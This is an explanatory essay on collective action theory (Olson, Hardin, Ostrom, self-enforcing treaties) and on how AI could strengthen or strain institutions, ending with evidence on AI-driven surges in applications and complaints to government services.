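# How AI could affect government institutions and collective action on shared problems

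## What institutions are and why shared problems need them

Some problems, such as pollution, overfishing and climate change, are too large for any one person, firm or country to solve. People deal with them through institutions, including states, courts, markets and the voluntary bodies known as civil society. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could strengthen these institutions, for instance by making information easier to obtain and paperwork easier to complete. It could also weaken them by overloading them with work or displacing the human judgement they depend on. Researchers disagree about which effect will be stronger, and the answer may well differ between institutions.

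### A fishery shared by many boats

In the late 1970s, about 100 fishers worked off Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, in 45 small boats. *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, an SES Library case study of how the fishers organised themselves, traces severe conflicts to the growth in the number of net fishers after 1960. Crews crowded the best sites and set their nets so close together that they kept fish from reaching one another's nets.

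Everyone could see the quarrel over crowding, but every fishery also has a slower problem, because fish caught this year do not breed for next year. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an extra haul earns a boat $100 and costs the fleet $300 in future catches. Spread over 45 boats, that is less than $7 each. A skipper who takes the extra haul is about $93 better off, whatever the others do. But if all 45 skippers reason this way, each earns $100 and loses $300.

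This is a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone gains if all contribute, but each gains more by leaving the contribution to others. In a fishery, contributing means limiting one's catch. A skipper who keeps fishing while the rest hold back is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Mancur Olson, Garrett Hardin and Elinor Ostrom produced the best-known models of when groups fail to solve this problem and when they succeed. Before them, Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of fishing. Nobody owns the fish, so any surplus attracts more boats until the surplus is gone.

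Fish and aquifers are common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people from using and are depleted by use. A public good is also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) draws this distinction and gives knowledge and weather forecasts as examples of public goods. A published survey of how many fish remain is also a public good, since any number of skippers can read it. Climate involves both kinds of resource. A stable climate is a public good, but emitters use up the atmosphere's room for further emissions, and Ostrom lists the global atmosphere among the common-pool resources. The distinction matters because people usually take too much from a common pool and contribute too little to a public good.

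In principle the skippers could negotiate a solution, but transaction costs stop them. These are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, checking compliance and enforcing an agreement. Coase (1991), in *The Institutional Structure of Production*, explained that if these costs were zero, the parties to a dispute would always negotiate the arrangement that made them richest as a group, regardless of who held which rights at the start. But the costs are never zero, and here 45 skippers form 990 possible pairs, and someone would have to monitor every promise at sea. Transaction costs also arise outside fishing. North (1993), in *Economic Performance through Time*, cites his estimate with John Wallis that transactions absorbed 45 percent of US national product in 1970.

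Alanya's fishers used a lottery and a simple rotation instead of striking 990 bargains. Each September they met in a coffee house, listed the named fishing sites and drew lots for them. Every crew then moved one site east each day until January, and one site west each day once the fish turned back, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. Cheating was easy to notice in such a small community, and offenders faced social sanctions, exclusion from later lotteries and sometimes threats of violence. The scheme dealt with the quarrel over sites, and according to the case study the fishers thought it fair. However, the recorded rules put no limit on the catch, so they did not address the slower problem of overfishing.

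### Institutions, organisations and the state

The lottery at Alanya is an institution, meaning a set of lasting rules, roles and expectations that shapes how people deal with one another. The fishers' cooperative, which ran the draw, is an organisation, a body that works within an institution. Only about half of the fishers belonged to the cooperative, so the two did not cover the same people. North compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. His definition of institutions includes formal rules such as laws, informal norms such as customs, and the way people enforce both. He also warns that formal rules mostly serve those who had the bargaining power to write them, and that an institution can last even if it is quite inefficient.

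Alanya's arrangement also had limits. The fishers deposited their contract with the mayor and the local gendarme, but it was not legally binding, and the cooperative had neither the legal authority nor the money to bring every fisher under its rules. A state can supply these things if it has the capacity. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which includes raising taxes, gathering information, administering and enforcing. *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021), which estimates state capacity from 1960 to 2015, uses three dimensions (extractive, administrative and coercive) and treats information as supporting them. AI affects information more directly than it affects anything else a government has, so there is good reason to count information as a fourth dimension.

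An institution that manages a fishery needs revenue first, because surveys, inspectors and patrol boats all cost money. Manuel Barange, who directs the fisheries division of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), told Mongabay (*Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par*, 2026) that tuna stocks attract investment in management because they are lucrative. For a low-value stock such as Senegalese sardinella, he said, setting up management would be "financially crippling".

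With information, the ministry knows how many fish there are and who is catching them. The level of detail matters a great deal, because a catch limit that suits the average of several stocks can be ruinous for the weakest. FAO used to assess European hake in the Mediterranean as a single stock and now assesses 12 stocks separately.

Administration turns what the ministry knows into licences, seasons and catch limits, and then handles the renewals and complaints. Governments often fail at this stage. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that tested a fraud-detection system. The system flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that these firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on a flag. A fisheries ministry with excellent satellite data would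 have the same problem if it had no procedure for suspending a licence.

A fine deters the skipper from taking the extra haul only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the haul's net gain of about $93. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed roughly $933. If half as many patrols means half the chance of being caught, the fine has to double.

The four parts depend on one another. Taxation needs records and enforcement, and enforcement needs tax money. This fits Hanson and Sigman's finding that their three dimensions of state capacity are strongly interrelated. Hanson and Sigman also distinguish what a state can do from what it chooses to do. For example, a government that could police its waters but doesn't because it prefers to please the fishing lobby does not lack capacity.

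Global figures suggest that management makes a large difference. Mongabay reports that FAO's 2026 assessment found 62.4 percent of stocks sustainably fished and 37.6 percent overfished. The sustainably fished stocks supplied 72.6 percent of assessed landings, a higher share that FAO attributes to better management of large, productive stocks. Barange regards insufficient management as a bigger problem than illegal fishing. Science Africa's *Overexploitation Depleting Fish Stocks, Sustainable Management Crucial*, which covers FAO's 2025 review, reports that more than 85 percent of stocks are sustainably fished off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada and around Australia and New Zealand, while more than half are overfished off northwest Africa. These regions also differ in wealth and many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to state capacity alone, but it is consistent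 with state capacity improving management.

### Courts, markets and civil society

Courts make enforcement credible. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection has an expected cost of $100, just enough to deter. If skippers believe that judges will throw out half of all fines, the expected cost drops to $50 and the extra haul is worth taking again. Deterrence also fails if they believe cases will take so long that nobody pays. Courts also bind the ministry, since a skipper who has lost a licence unfairly can challenge the decision there. They also give the users of a resource a place to settle who may take how much. Ostrom studied water producers in California who were pumping a coastal aquifer faster than it refilled, and seawater was seeping in. They met in a private association, faced one another in court, and went to the legislature to promote a special district for replenishing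 the basin.

Markets contribute prices and contracts. Once a government has capped the total catch and divided it into shares, boats can buy and sell those shares, and the fishing shifts to the crews who can do it most cheaply, without any official having to work out who they are. But the cap has to come from outside the market. Coase argued that traders exchange rights to do certain things, rather than physical objects, and that the legal system determines those rights. Even a stock exchange, the textbook case of free competition, has detailed rules about what members may trade, when, and how they settle trades. If nobody has defined the rights or limited the total catch, a high price for fish brings out more boats.

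Civil society adds organised pressure and local rule-making. North observes that a single voter has little reason to become informed, because one vote almost never decides the outcome. A fishers' union or a conservation group can study an issue on behalf of thousands of people and press the ministry on what it finds. Certification bodies instead try to influence buyers, by labelling seafood that meets a standard. Alanya shows that local rule-making can work with little help from the state. But at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, two other fishing grounds in Turkey, fishers failed to establish effective rules and the waters became badly overcrowded.

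### What AI systems can do, and the two ways they reach an institution

At the end of 2026, four abilities of AI systems matter most for institutions. AI systems can draft legal and official text, such as an appeal against a refused licence or the ministry's reply to it. They can carry out multi-step tasks. They can classify large bodies of data, so an office could check every logbook in a fleet instead of a sample. They can also persuade people by adapting arguments to each person. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text), that uses tools and takes steps towards a goal with some autonomy. An agent asked to contest a fine might look up the regulation, write the appeal, file it through the ministry's website and keep track of the deadline.

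These abilities have grown so quickly that any written account of them is soon out of date. Bullock and colleagues cited a model that solved 49 percent of the problems in a test of real software engineering as an early sign of promise in agents, and the systems of late 2026 score well above that. Two of their cautions have held up better. The first is that offices adopt a technology much more slowly than laboratories improve it, because of old computer systems, missing skills and public distrust. The second is that AI can be unreliable. In a field experiment they cite, with more than 750 management consultants, AI help raised the number of tasks completed by 12.2 percent and the quality of the work by over 40 percent, but made results worse on tasks beyond the system's abilities. Later models can handle more tasks, but an official still has to know whether a given case is one of them.

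AI can affect an institution by changing how much work it receives. If an appeal takes five minutes to produce instead of a weekend, more people will appeal, including some with good cases who would once have given up. An office that can decide 20 appeals a week but receives 25 will have a backlog of 260 after a year. AI can also reduce the work by helping applicants complete forms correctly the first time, which saves a round of letters.

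AI can also change how an institution works internally, when officials, judges or charity staff use it to sort, draft and decide. If automated analysis made stock surveys much cheaper, for example, a fisheries ministry might be able to afford to manage stocks like the sardinella. Bullock and colleagues examine changes in the discretionary decisions of individual officials, the structure of agencies, and the channels through which citizens correct their governments. They see dangers both in a state that becomes too strong and in one that loses control. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) is far more pessimistic. It argues that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from one another, damaging the very things which civic institutions such as the rule of law and a free press depend on. The argument is based on the character of the technology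 rather than on measured harm. It is strongest where an institution depends on people learning from and checking their colleagues, and weaker for routine work such as adding up catch reports.

The two routes can reinforce each other. For example, a ministry that cannot keep up with appeals written by AI has an obvious reason to use AI to answer them.

### Breakdown and poor performance

Institutional breakdown is the lasting failure of an institution to perform its basic function, whether or not the organisation still exists. Inefficiency alone should not count as breakdown, because on North's account most institutions in history have been inefficient. A ministry that sets catch limits a little too high, favours the big operators and takes a year to answer an appeal is performing poorly, but it has not broken down, because its limits still affect how people fish.

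An institution starts to break down when people stop expecting one another to follow its rules. If skippers expect others to ignore the catch limits, each sees no point in being the only one to hold back, and the same thing happens the next season. The ministry may keep its staff and budget and go on issuing licences throughout. An institution can also survive the loss of its organisation, as it would have in Alanya if the cooperative had closed but the crews had kept drawing lots each September.

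The two conditions are hard to tell apart from outside, because a high share of overfished stocks could result from weak rules that people obey or strict rules that everyone ignores. Better evidence would come from behaviour, such as whether boats change course when a ground closes, whether offenders pay their fines, and whether people still bring their grievances. Deciding how long a failure must continue before it counts as lasting takes judgement. One season of ignored limits may just be a bad year, but a decade of them is clearly a breakdown.

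## Theories of collective action and institutional capacity

### Olson on large groups

People who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when they all agree on what they should do. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave what is still the standard explanation. He argued that each member of a large group bears the full burden of contributing but receives only a small share of the benefit. His argument challenged the assumption, then common among economists and political scientists, that a group of self-interested people would pursue the group's interests much as one person pursues his own.

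A member who gets a large enough share of the benefit may still pay for everyone. Suppose a survey of fish stocks costs $10,000 and is worth $30,000 to a fleet (the figures are invented). Under Olson's condition, a member gains by paying for the whole survey if its share of the benefit is greater than the cost divided by the total benefit, which here is one third. A company that lands half the catch gets $15,000 of the benefit, so it will buy the survey alone. If 45 boats land equal catches, each gets only about $667, so none will buy it alone.

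Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from a shared good even after paying its entire cost. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice who contributes. It may or may not succeed, and can do so only with some coordination. In a "latent" group, nobody is noticeably affected by whether any one member contributes. He argued that larger groups do worse because each member's share of the benefit is smaller, a few members are less likely to gain enough to pay for the good themselves, and organising costs more.

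Olson argued that a latent group will act only if it has selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that each member receives depending on whether they contribute. Exclusion from the next lottery for fishing sites at Alanya was one such punishment. Olson thought that most labour unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership, because a worker gets the higher wage the union wins whether or not he pays dues.

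Groups with unequal members can provide a shared good more easily, but the larger members carry more of the burden. In the example above, the company pays for the survey and the small boats use it for free. Olson described this as a tendency for the small to exploit the great, and suggested it could help explain why large countries carry disproportionate shares of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

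Some of Olson's evidence is weak. He cited research by John James, who found that in a large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. That fits Olson's theory, but a bank may give decisions to small committees for reasons unrelated to free-riding, such as speed.

In Olson's definition, how noticeable a contribution is depends on what members actually know, not only on the size of the group. If every skipper could see every other skipper's catch, a fleet of several hundred boats might behave like an intermediate group. Olson doubted that groups could do much to make contributions more visible, and he knew of none that had done much beyond improving information. However, AI may improve information cheaply.

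### Hardin's pasture

Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) concerns overuse, whereas Olson wrote about shared benefits that nobody pays for. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all, where each herder keeps the full gain from adding an animal but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so the herds grow until the grass is gone. He concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", and many readers took this to mean that only private ownership or government coercion could save a shared resource.

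The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes Hardin's pasture as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone prefers universal cooperation to none. Many free-rider problems lack this structure. For example, a person might avoid paying for a police force that millions of others fund, but join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police.

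Hardin also assumed that nobody governed the pasture. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates the standard objection that Hardin modelled open access and mistook it for shared ownership in general. Real pastures and fisheries often belong to a known group with its own rules. But Hardin's reasoning is still persuasive where nobody can keep newcomers out.

### A contribution game with ten players

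A simple game illustrates the incentives. Ten people can each put 1 into a pool or keep it. An organiser triples the pool and divides it equally among all ten, including those who gave nothing. Each contribution of 1 therefore becomes 3 and returns 0.3 to the contributor, who ends up 0.7 worse off than if they had kept it.

If all ten players contribute, each gains 2, and if none do, nobody gains. But if only nine contribute, the free-rider gains 2.7 and the others gain 1.7 each. A player always does better by 0.7 by withholding, so self-interested players all withhold and together give up a gain of 20.

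If people who withhold are detected with probability *p* and fined *f*, the deterrent is the expected fine, *p* times *f*, as with the skippers' fines. Contributing leaves a person at least as well off as withholding when that product is at least 0.7. A fine of 2 requires a detection probability of 0.35, and a fine of 7 requires only 0.1. Mistaken fines weaken the deterrent, because if inspectors also fine contributors with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) times *f* at least 0.7. With a fine of 2 and a false-accusation rate of 5 percent, *p* has to rise from 0.35 to 0.40.

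Someone also has to pay for inspections. Checking each of the ten players with probability 0.35 takes 3.5 checks per round on average. If each check costs 6, the total is 21, which is more than the 20 the group gains from cooperating. If each check costs 2, the total is 7 and the group comes out 13 ahead. But inspection is itself a public good, and each player would rather someone else paid for it.

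### When the players meet again

People who deal with one another repeatedly have another reason to contribute. Suppose each player contributes until someone defects, then stops for good. Let *w* be the value of a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now, allowing for impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Contributing forever is worth 2/(1 − *w*), while defecting brings 2.7 once and nothing afterwards, so cooperation can hold if *w* is at least 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26.

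The condition becomes stricter if cheating takes time to discover. A player who can free-ride for two rounds before anyone notices collects 2.7 twice, so *w* has to be at least 0.51.

The result shows that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen, because a group in which everyone always withholds is also stable. The punishment is also implausible because nine people would have to give up all future gains after a tenth cheated once. Ostrom and her colleagues found no group of resource users that did this.

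AI could change most of the terms in these conditions, and it could either raise or lower nearly all of them. The directions in the table follow from the model, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effects.

| Term | How AI could help cooperation | How AI could hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of contributing (0.7) | Cheaper clean technology lowers it | Better tools for finding fish or oil raise the profit from overuse |
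| Chance of detection (*p*) | Automated checks of records and satellite images raise it | Forged records and better evasion lower it |
| False accusations (*q*) | More accurate screening lowers them | Careless automated flags raise them |
| Fine actually collected (*f*) | Faster casework raises it | A flood of appeals lowers it |
| Delay before discovery | Continuous monitoring shortens it | Fabricated evidence lengthens it |
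| Weight of the future (*w*) | Better forecasts make later losses harder to ignore | Rapid change makes people less sure that they will deal with one another again |
| Cost of organising | Drafting and translation become cheaper | Each party can produce more proposals for the rest to read |

Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* (2025) describes some helpful uses of AI, such as language models that summarise national climate pledges or mediate discussions. It also warns that language models invent facts, and that climate decisions involve value judgements and questions of distribution that can produce gridlock even when information is good. All ten players in the game want the same thing, but members of real groups often want different things, and a better estimate of *p* would not settle who should bear the cost.

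### What people do in experiments

In laboratory versions of the contribution game, people give more at first than self-interest predicts, then slowly reduce their contributions towards the predicted level. Players start off worse in games about overusing a shared resource. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave eight players tokens to invest either at a fixed return or in a shared resource that paid less as more people used it. The group earned most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource. The predicted total for self-interested players was 64, but the real players, who could not talk to one another, put in even more.

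The researchers then let the players talk face to face between rounds. This raised their earnings substantially, although theory predicted no effect because players still made their decisions in private and nobody enforced their promises. Players also paid to fine one another, which a purely self-interested person would not do, but they did it too much, and the cost of the fines cancelled out much of the gain. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90 percent of the possible earnings after subtracting the fines.

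An experiment in ten Colombian villages points to a risk that the condition on *p* and *f* leaves out. In five villages, forest users played a harvesting game and could talk to one another. In the other five, they faced an official limit, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the official limit harvested more. The regulation likely displaced people's own willingness to hold back but was too weak to replace it. Weak enforcement can therefore be worse than none. The simple model cannot represent this effect because its players start with no willingness to hold back.

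Some evidence suggests that experimental games can reveal how people really fish, even when played for small sums. Fishers on a lake in northeastern Brazil who contributed more in an experiment also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape.

These results contradict Olson and Hardin's predictions for groups whose members can talk, know one another's reputations and choose their own penalties. The predictions hold up much better among anonymous people who cannot communicate, and large groups often resemble this case. The Stockholm Resilience Centre names anonymity and the lack of effective enforcement as the main reasons cooperation is difficult in large groups.

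### Ostrom's field cases and eight principles

Ostrom answered Hardin mainly by pointing to places where people had already solved the problem. Her team screened more than 500 case studies for ones detailed enough to compare. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take, without any government management. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well.

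Elinor Ostrom first looked for specific rules that led to successful management of shared resources, but had to give up. The cases she studied contained 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about how users could harvest it, and the rules that worked varied from place to place. She found more regularity in the general features of long-lasting institutions, and called these features design principles.

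1. Boundaries are clear. Users know who may take from the resource and where the resource ends. If any newcomer can enter a fishery, the existing crews have little reason to leave fish in the water.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more out also put more in. A closed season copied from another coast may miss the months when the local fish breed.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Garrido-Merchán considers this the sharpest difference between a commons and a firm, where the owners set the rules, or a regulator, which works by statute.
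4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users, and they watch the resource as well as the people. At Alanya crews could easily see who was fishing out of turn, but that did not tell them how many fish were left.
5. Penalties start low and grow with repeated offences. A crew that breaks a rule in a bad week can pay a little and remain in the scheme.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home, whether with one another or with officials.
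7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules. Without this, a rule-breaker can appeal to the authorities over the heads of the group.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, people organise its management in several layers. For example, each village might run its own canal while a federation of villages divides the river.

A review of more than 100 later studies found that two-thirds of them supported the principles. Studies of forests are consistent with this. Across 178 groups of forest users, more monitoring was associated with denser forest, while a comparison of 163 forests found no difference in density between officially protected forests and others. In Nepal, researchers found that farmer-run irrigation systems outperformed government-run ones in crop yield, upkeep and the supply of water to the farthest fields, after controlling for environmental differences.

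All of this evidence is correlational. Farmers may take on the systems that are easiest to run, and people may monitor a forest because it is still worth guarding. Researchers are also more likely to have studied institutions that lasted for generations than those that collapsed after two seasons. The cases refute the claim that users can never govern themselves, but they don't show how often an average group would succeed.

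The eighth principle leads to what Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision-making are formally independent but take one another into account. She had studied an example in her early work on American policing. Reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones to save money. Her team compared departments serving similar neighbourhoods and found no case in which a large centralised department did better overall. Some tasks, such as running a crime laboratory, did benefit from scale, and the most efficient metropolitan areas had many departments on patrol but only a few providing such services.

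### Why local success does not scale easily

The principles are hard to apply to the atmosphere. No group can keep anyone from emitting into it, so there is no boundary between users and outsiders. Billions of people cannot meet to revise the rules, and a country that dislikes how others behave cannot leave. Repeated dealings also help less, because the worst damage falls on people who are not yet born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that climate change is a free-rider problem among nations, which persist over time, but not among individuals. Old and rich people who emit today will mostly not suffer for it, so they would not be better off if their whole generation had emitted less.

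Supporters of polycentric governance answer that cities, regions and firms can act without waiting for a world agreement, and can learn from one another. This works best where action also brings a local benefit, such as cleaner air from electric buses. A city receives only a tiny share of the global benefit from its emissions cuts, so that benefit alone gives it little incentive to act. Its cuts can also push polluting factories elsewhere. Local governments are well placed to handle building standards and transport, but carbon prices often need central control to prevent this leakage.

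### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

No world government can fine a country for staying out of a climate treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore studied self-enforcing treaties, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such a treaty can attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

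A simplified version of his argument uses the same game, with the ten players as countries. Suppose that countries in a treaty decide together whether to contribute. If the treaty has three members, each contribution costs 1 and returns 0.9 to the three combined, so they don't contribute. With four members it returns 1.2, so they do. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop contributing, so no member gains by leaving. But if there were five members, one could leave and gain 1.2 instead of 0.5, because the other four would still contribute. The treaty therefore settles at four members and yields a total gain of 8 out of a possible 20. If 190 countries each received 0.3 from every contribution, the treaty would still have only four members.

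Suppose instead that each contribution grows by a factor of only 1.1. Contributing is then worthwhile only if all ten countries join. All ten do, but each gains just 0.1.

Negotiators can also attract more members by asking less of each. If leaving a treaty hurts a government, through embarrassment, as much as a loss of 0.1 would, all ten countries will stay in a treaty that requires each to contribute 0.14, because leaving would save each of them slightly less than 0.1. The total gain is then 2.8, well below what the four members making deeper cuts achieved. Broad participation and deep cuts are hard to combine because deeper cuts increase what a country gains by staying out.

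The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. Several of its features changed countries' incentives. Members agreed to stop trading in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Suppose joining costs a country 0.7, and such a ban costs an outsider 0.1 for each member. Once eight countries have joined, staying out costs 0.8, so the rest have reason to join. With fewer members, the ban is too weak to attract anyone, so the terms for starting a treaty matter. The Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The ban also kept CFC production from moving to non-members, which gave members their own reason to enforce it.

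From 1990, a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. The problem was also easier than climate change. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs and were able to develop substitutes. The US government estimated that the country would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, which made the world something like one of Olson's privileged groups. Fossil fuels are used to produce nearly everything, so a comparable trade ban would cost the members far more.

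### What a capable state adds

Within a country, a government can solve the problem of who pays the inspector by taxing everyone. Thomas Hobbes argued more generally in 1651 that everyone is better off under a ruler strong enough to punish those who attack others. But a ruler with unlimited power can also persecute opponents, so Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty exists in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong. Treaties also need capable states, because a government that signs one must make its own firms comply.

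The contribution game leaves out people who lose from collective action. Suppose one of the ten players gets nothing from the pool and the other nine share the 30. That player loses the 1 he contributes, as a coal miner might lose income under a climate policy. The other nine could repay him for about 0.11 each and still be far ahead. But the miner will accept such a deal only if he believes the money will arrive, which depends on the government being able to find and pay the people affected.

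Government promises must also survive elections. For example, a company might consider spending $100 million on a clean factory that will return $150 million if a carbon price lasts and $50 million if the next government repeals it. The factory is worth building only if the company thinks the policy has at least an even chance of surviving. Governments can raise that chance by making repeal difficult, for instance through a constitutional provision or an independent regulator, though this also makes the policy harder to correct. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on climate policy, concludes that such devices make reversal harder but cannot stop a government that is determined to do it.

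### What studies of climate policy have found

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from reforms and shocks that let researchers compare similar places or periods. Campos and colleagues report a study of 169 countries from 2000 to 2021 that used the different dates at which governments set up climate ministries. A new ministry cut emissions by a cumulative 1.06 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person after five years. The effect appeared only in states with high administrative capacity, and in weak states it was indistinguishable from zero. Governments choose when to create a ministry, so some of the effect could reflect a wider commitment to climate policy. Still, the difference between strong and weak states supports the idea that a new organisation needs administrative capacity to be effective.

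The oil shocks of the 1970s put pressure on many governments at once, so their responses can be compared. Countries with proportional representation (in which parties win seats in line with their votes) and strong welfare states kept their fuel taxes high, but only where labour unions supported the policy or stayed neutral. Countries with winner-take-all elections let theirs fall by 20 to 40 percent in real terms over the following decade.

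Compensation can win over some of the people who lose from a policy. In Spain, coal-mining towns covered by an agreement to support workers and local investment gave the governing party 1.8 percentage points more of the vote than similar towns without closures. But the prospect of payment encourages people to hold out for more. Germany's coal phase-out came with 40 billion euros in support and a timetable running to 2038.

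The harm from broken promises is harder to observe directly. One study modelled American electricity companies, whose regulators may cut their permitted returns after they build a power plant. It estimated that if regulators could credibly commit not to do this, the companies' long-run investment would rise by 59 percent. That figure depends on the model and concerns utilities in general rather than clean energy.

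Much of the remaining evidence is correlational. Across 163 countries, better control of corruption is associated with about 2 to 5 percent less pollution, and a stronger rule of law with faster adoption of renewable energy. Richer countries tend to have both better government and different industries, so these correlations don't establish causation. Another study found that better governance was associated with lower emissions in emerging economies and higher emissions in advanced ones. Campos and colleagues suggest that general measures of governance capture a state's capacity but not its aims, and a state can use that capacity to build coal plants.

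In the same kind of data, each additional climate law is associated with modestly lower emissions, by 0.78 percent in the short run and 1.79 percent in the long run. Countries with more opportunities to block legislation adopt fewer climate policies, but these opportunities can also protect existing policies. In 2012, Germany's upper house used its veto to protect renewable energy subsidies from cuts.

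People's beliefs about each other also affect whether they cooperate. In a survey covering 125 countries, 69 percent of respondents were willing to contribute to climate action, but on average they thought only 43 percent of others were. In the repeated game, this kind of mistake could keep a group from cooperating even though most of its members are willing to. Correcting the mistake does not always help. In an experiment, telling Americans that most of the country supported climate policy increased their own support, but telling them that most people in their region supported it could reduce their support.

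## How cheaper applications and complaints strain public services

Governments spend much of their administrative capacity answering people who apply for something, object to a decision or complain. They rarely hear from everyone with grounds to ask, because dealing with government involves learning, paperwork and stress, together known as administrative burden. AI can reduce this burden and help people who would once have given up, but many offices have enough staff only because some people give up.

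### Three kinds of burden

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses a standard division of administrative burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs, and matches each to things that AI agents can do. For a man who might qualify for a disability benefit, the learning costs are finding out that the benefit exists, what the rules mean and whether he meets them. An agent can search for benefits, explain the rules in plain language and compare them with his circumstances.

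Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, collecting medical records, writing an appeal and meeting deadlines. An AI agent can draft the text, attach the records and track the dates. Psychological costs include the strain of explaining the same illness to one stranger after another and waiting without news. An agent can store the details of the case, check its progress and make follow-up calls.

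In almost all the cases Schmitz and colleagues found, people used a language model to write the text and did everything else by hand. They found no evidence yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own.

### When a person files

In a simple model, a person files a claim when the chance of success multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost of filing. A hypothetical $500 claim with a 10 percent chance of success has an expected value of $50, so it is not worth filing if that takes $80 of time and trouble. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the lowest chance of success that justifies filing drops from 16 percent to 1 percent.

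Making claims easier to file with AI encourages weak and inflated ones. A tenant in New Zealand used AI to claim $40,000 over problems including unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer, but won $80, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase in three years*.

Easier filing also encourages strong claims, because filing is harder for some people than for others. Suppose two people each have a 90 percent chance of getting $500, so each claim is worth $450 on average. A healthy graduate will file if the effort is as much of a burden to her as losing $80. For someone who is ill or reads the language poorly, the same form might be as much of a burden as losing $600, so he won't file even though his claim is just as good. If AI reduces that burden to the equivalent of $50, he will.

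Few people make this calculation, and shame or confusion can stop a person from filing a clearly worthwhile claim. Schmitz and colleagues argue that the rule still often describes how a whole population behaves. They add that AI could also raise the benefit of filing, by making a submission more persuasive or by ensuring that the applicant asks for everything due. Firms that file claims for a share of the payout have long used templates to file in bulk, for example over delayed flights, and they have good reason to adopt AI.

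### Why a small surge can cause long delays

Suppose an office can decide 1,000 cases a week. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, and the average delay is proportional to 1/(1,000 − weekly arrivals). If arrivals rise from 900 to 990 a week, spare capacity falls from 100 cases a week to 10, so a 10 percent increase in cases makes the delay ten times as long. The office needs spare capacity to catch up after a busy week, and it now has very little. If arrivals stay above 1,000 a week, the backlog grows without limit.

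Longer cases increase delays just as additional cases do. If 900 cases still arrive each week but each takes 10 percent longer, the office can decide only about 909 a week, and the delay becomes 11 times as long.

This illustration is not a forecast, because real offices can pay overtime, put urgent cases first or skim the long ones. But Schmitz and colleagues note that many services run close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or laws that require them to keep overheads low.

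Suppose that 30 of the 90 extra cases in the model come from people who are owed money and would not have claimed it before applying became easier. Those 30 people gain, but all 990 applicants, including those with urgent needs, wait ten times as long.

### The evidence for agentic flooding

Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, and the surge substantially strains the service. They define agents broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. They looked for examples in 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and immigration, across 12 countries (the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Estonia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Brazil and Australia).

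A language model with web search proposed 2,288 candidate services, and language models then researched and reviewed most of them. A human made the final decision on each. To be included, a case needed a specific, plausible way in which AI could make the service easier or less expensive to use, evidence of a change in demand consistent with that effect, and a government source or reputable third party attributing the change to AI. Only 84 cases in 11 countries met all three criteria.

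Government officials blamed AI for the surge in 58 of the 84 cases (69 percent). In 87 percent, the surge came from people using language models to produce legally sophisticated text easily. Requests became more complex in 90 percent of cases and more numerous in 60 percent, and half saw both changes. Courts and legal services supplied the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (9).

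The paper states that its data do not show that AI caused these surges or how common flooding is. It includes only cases of flooding, and only 25 of the 84 have figures for volume over time. Some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

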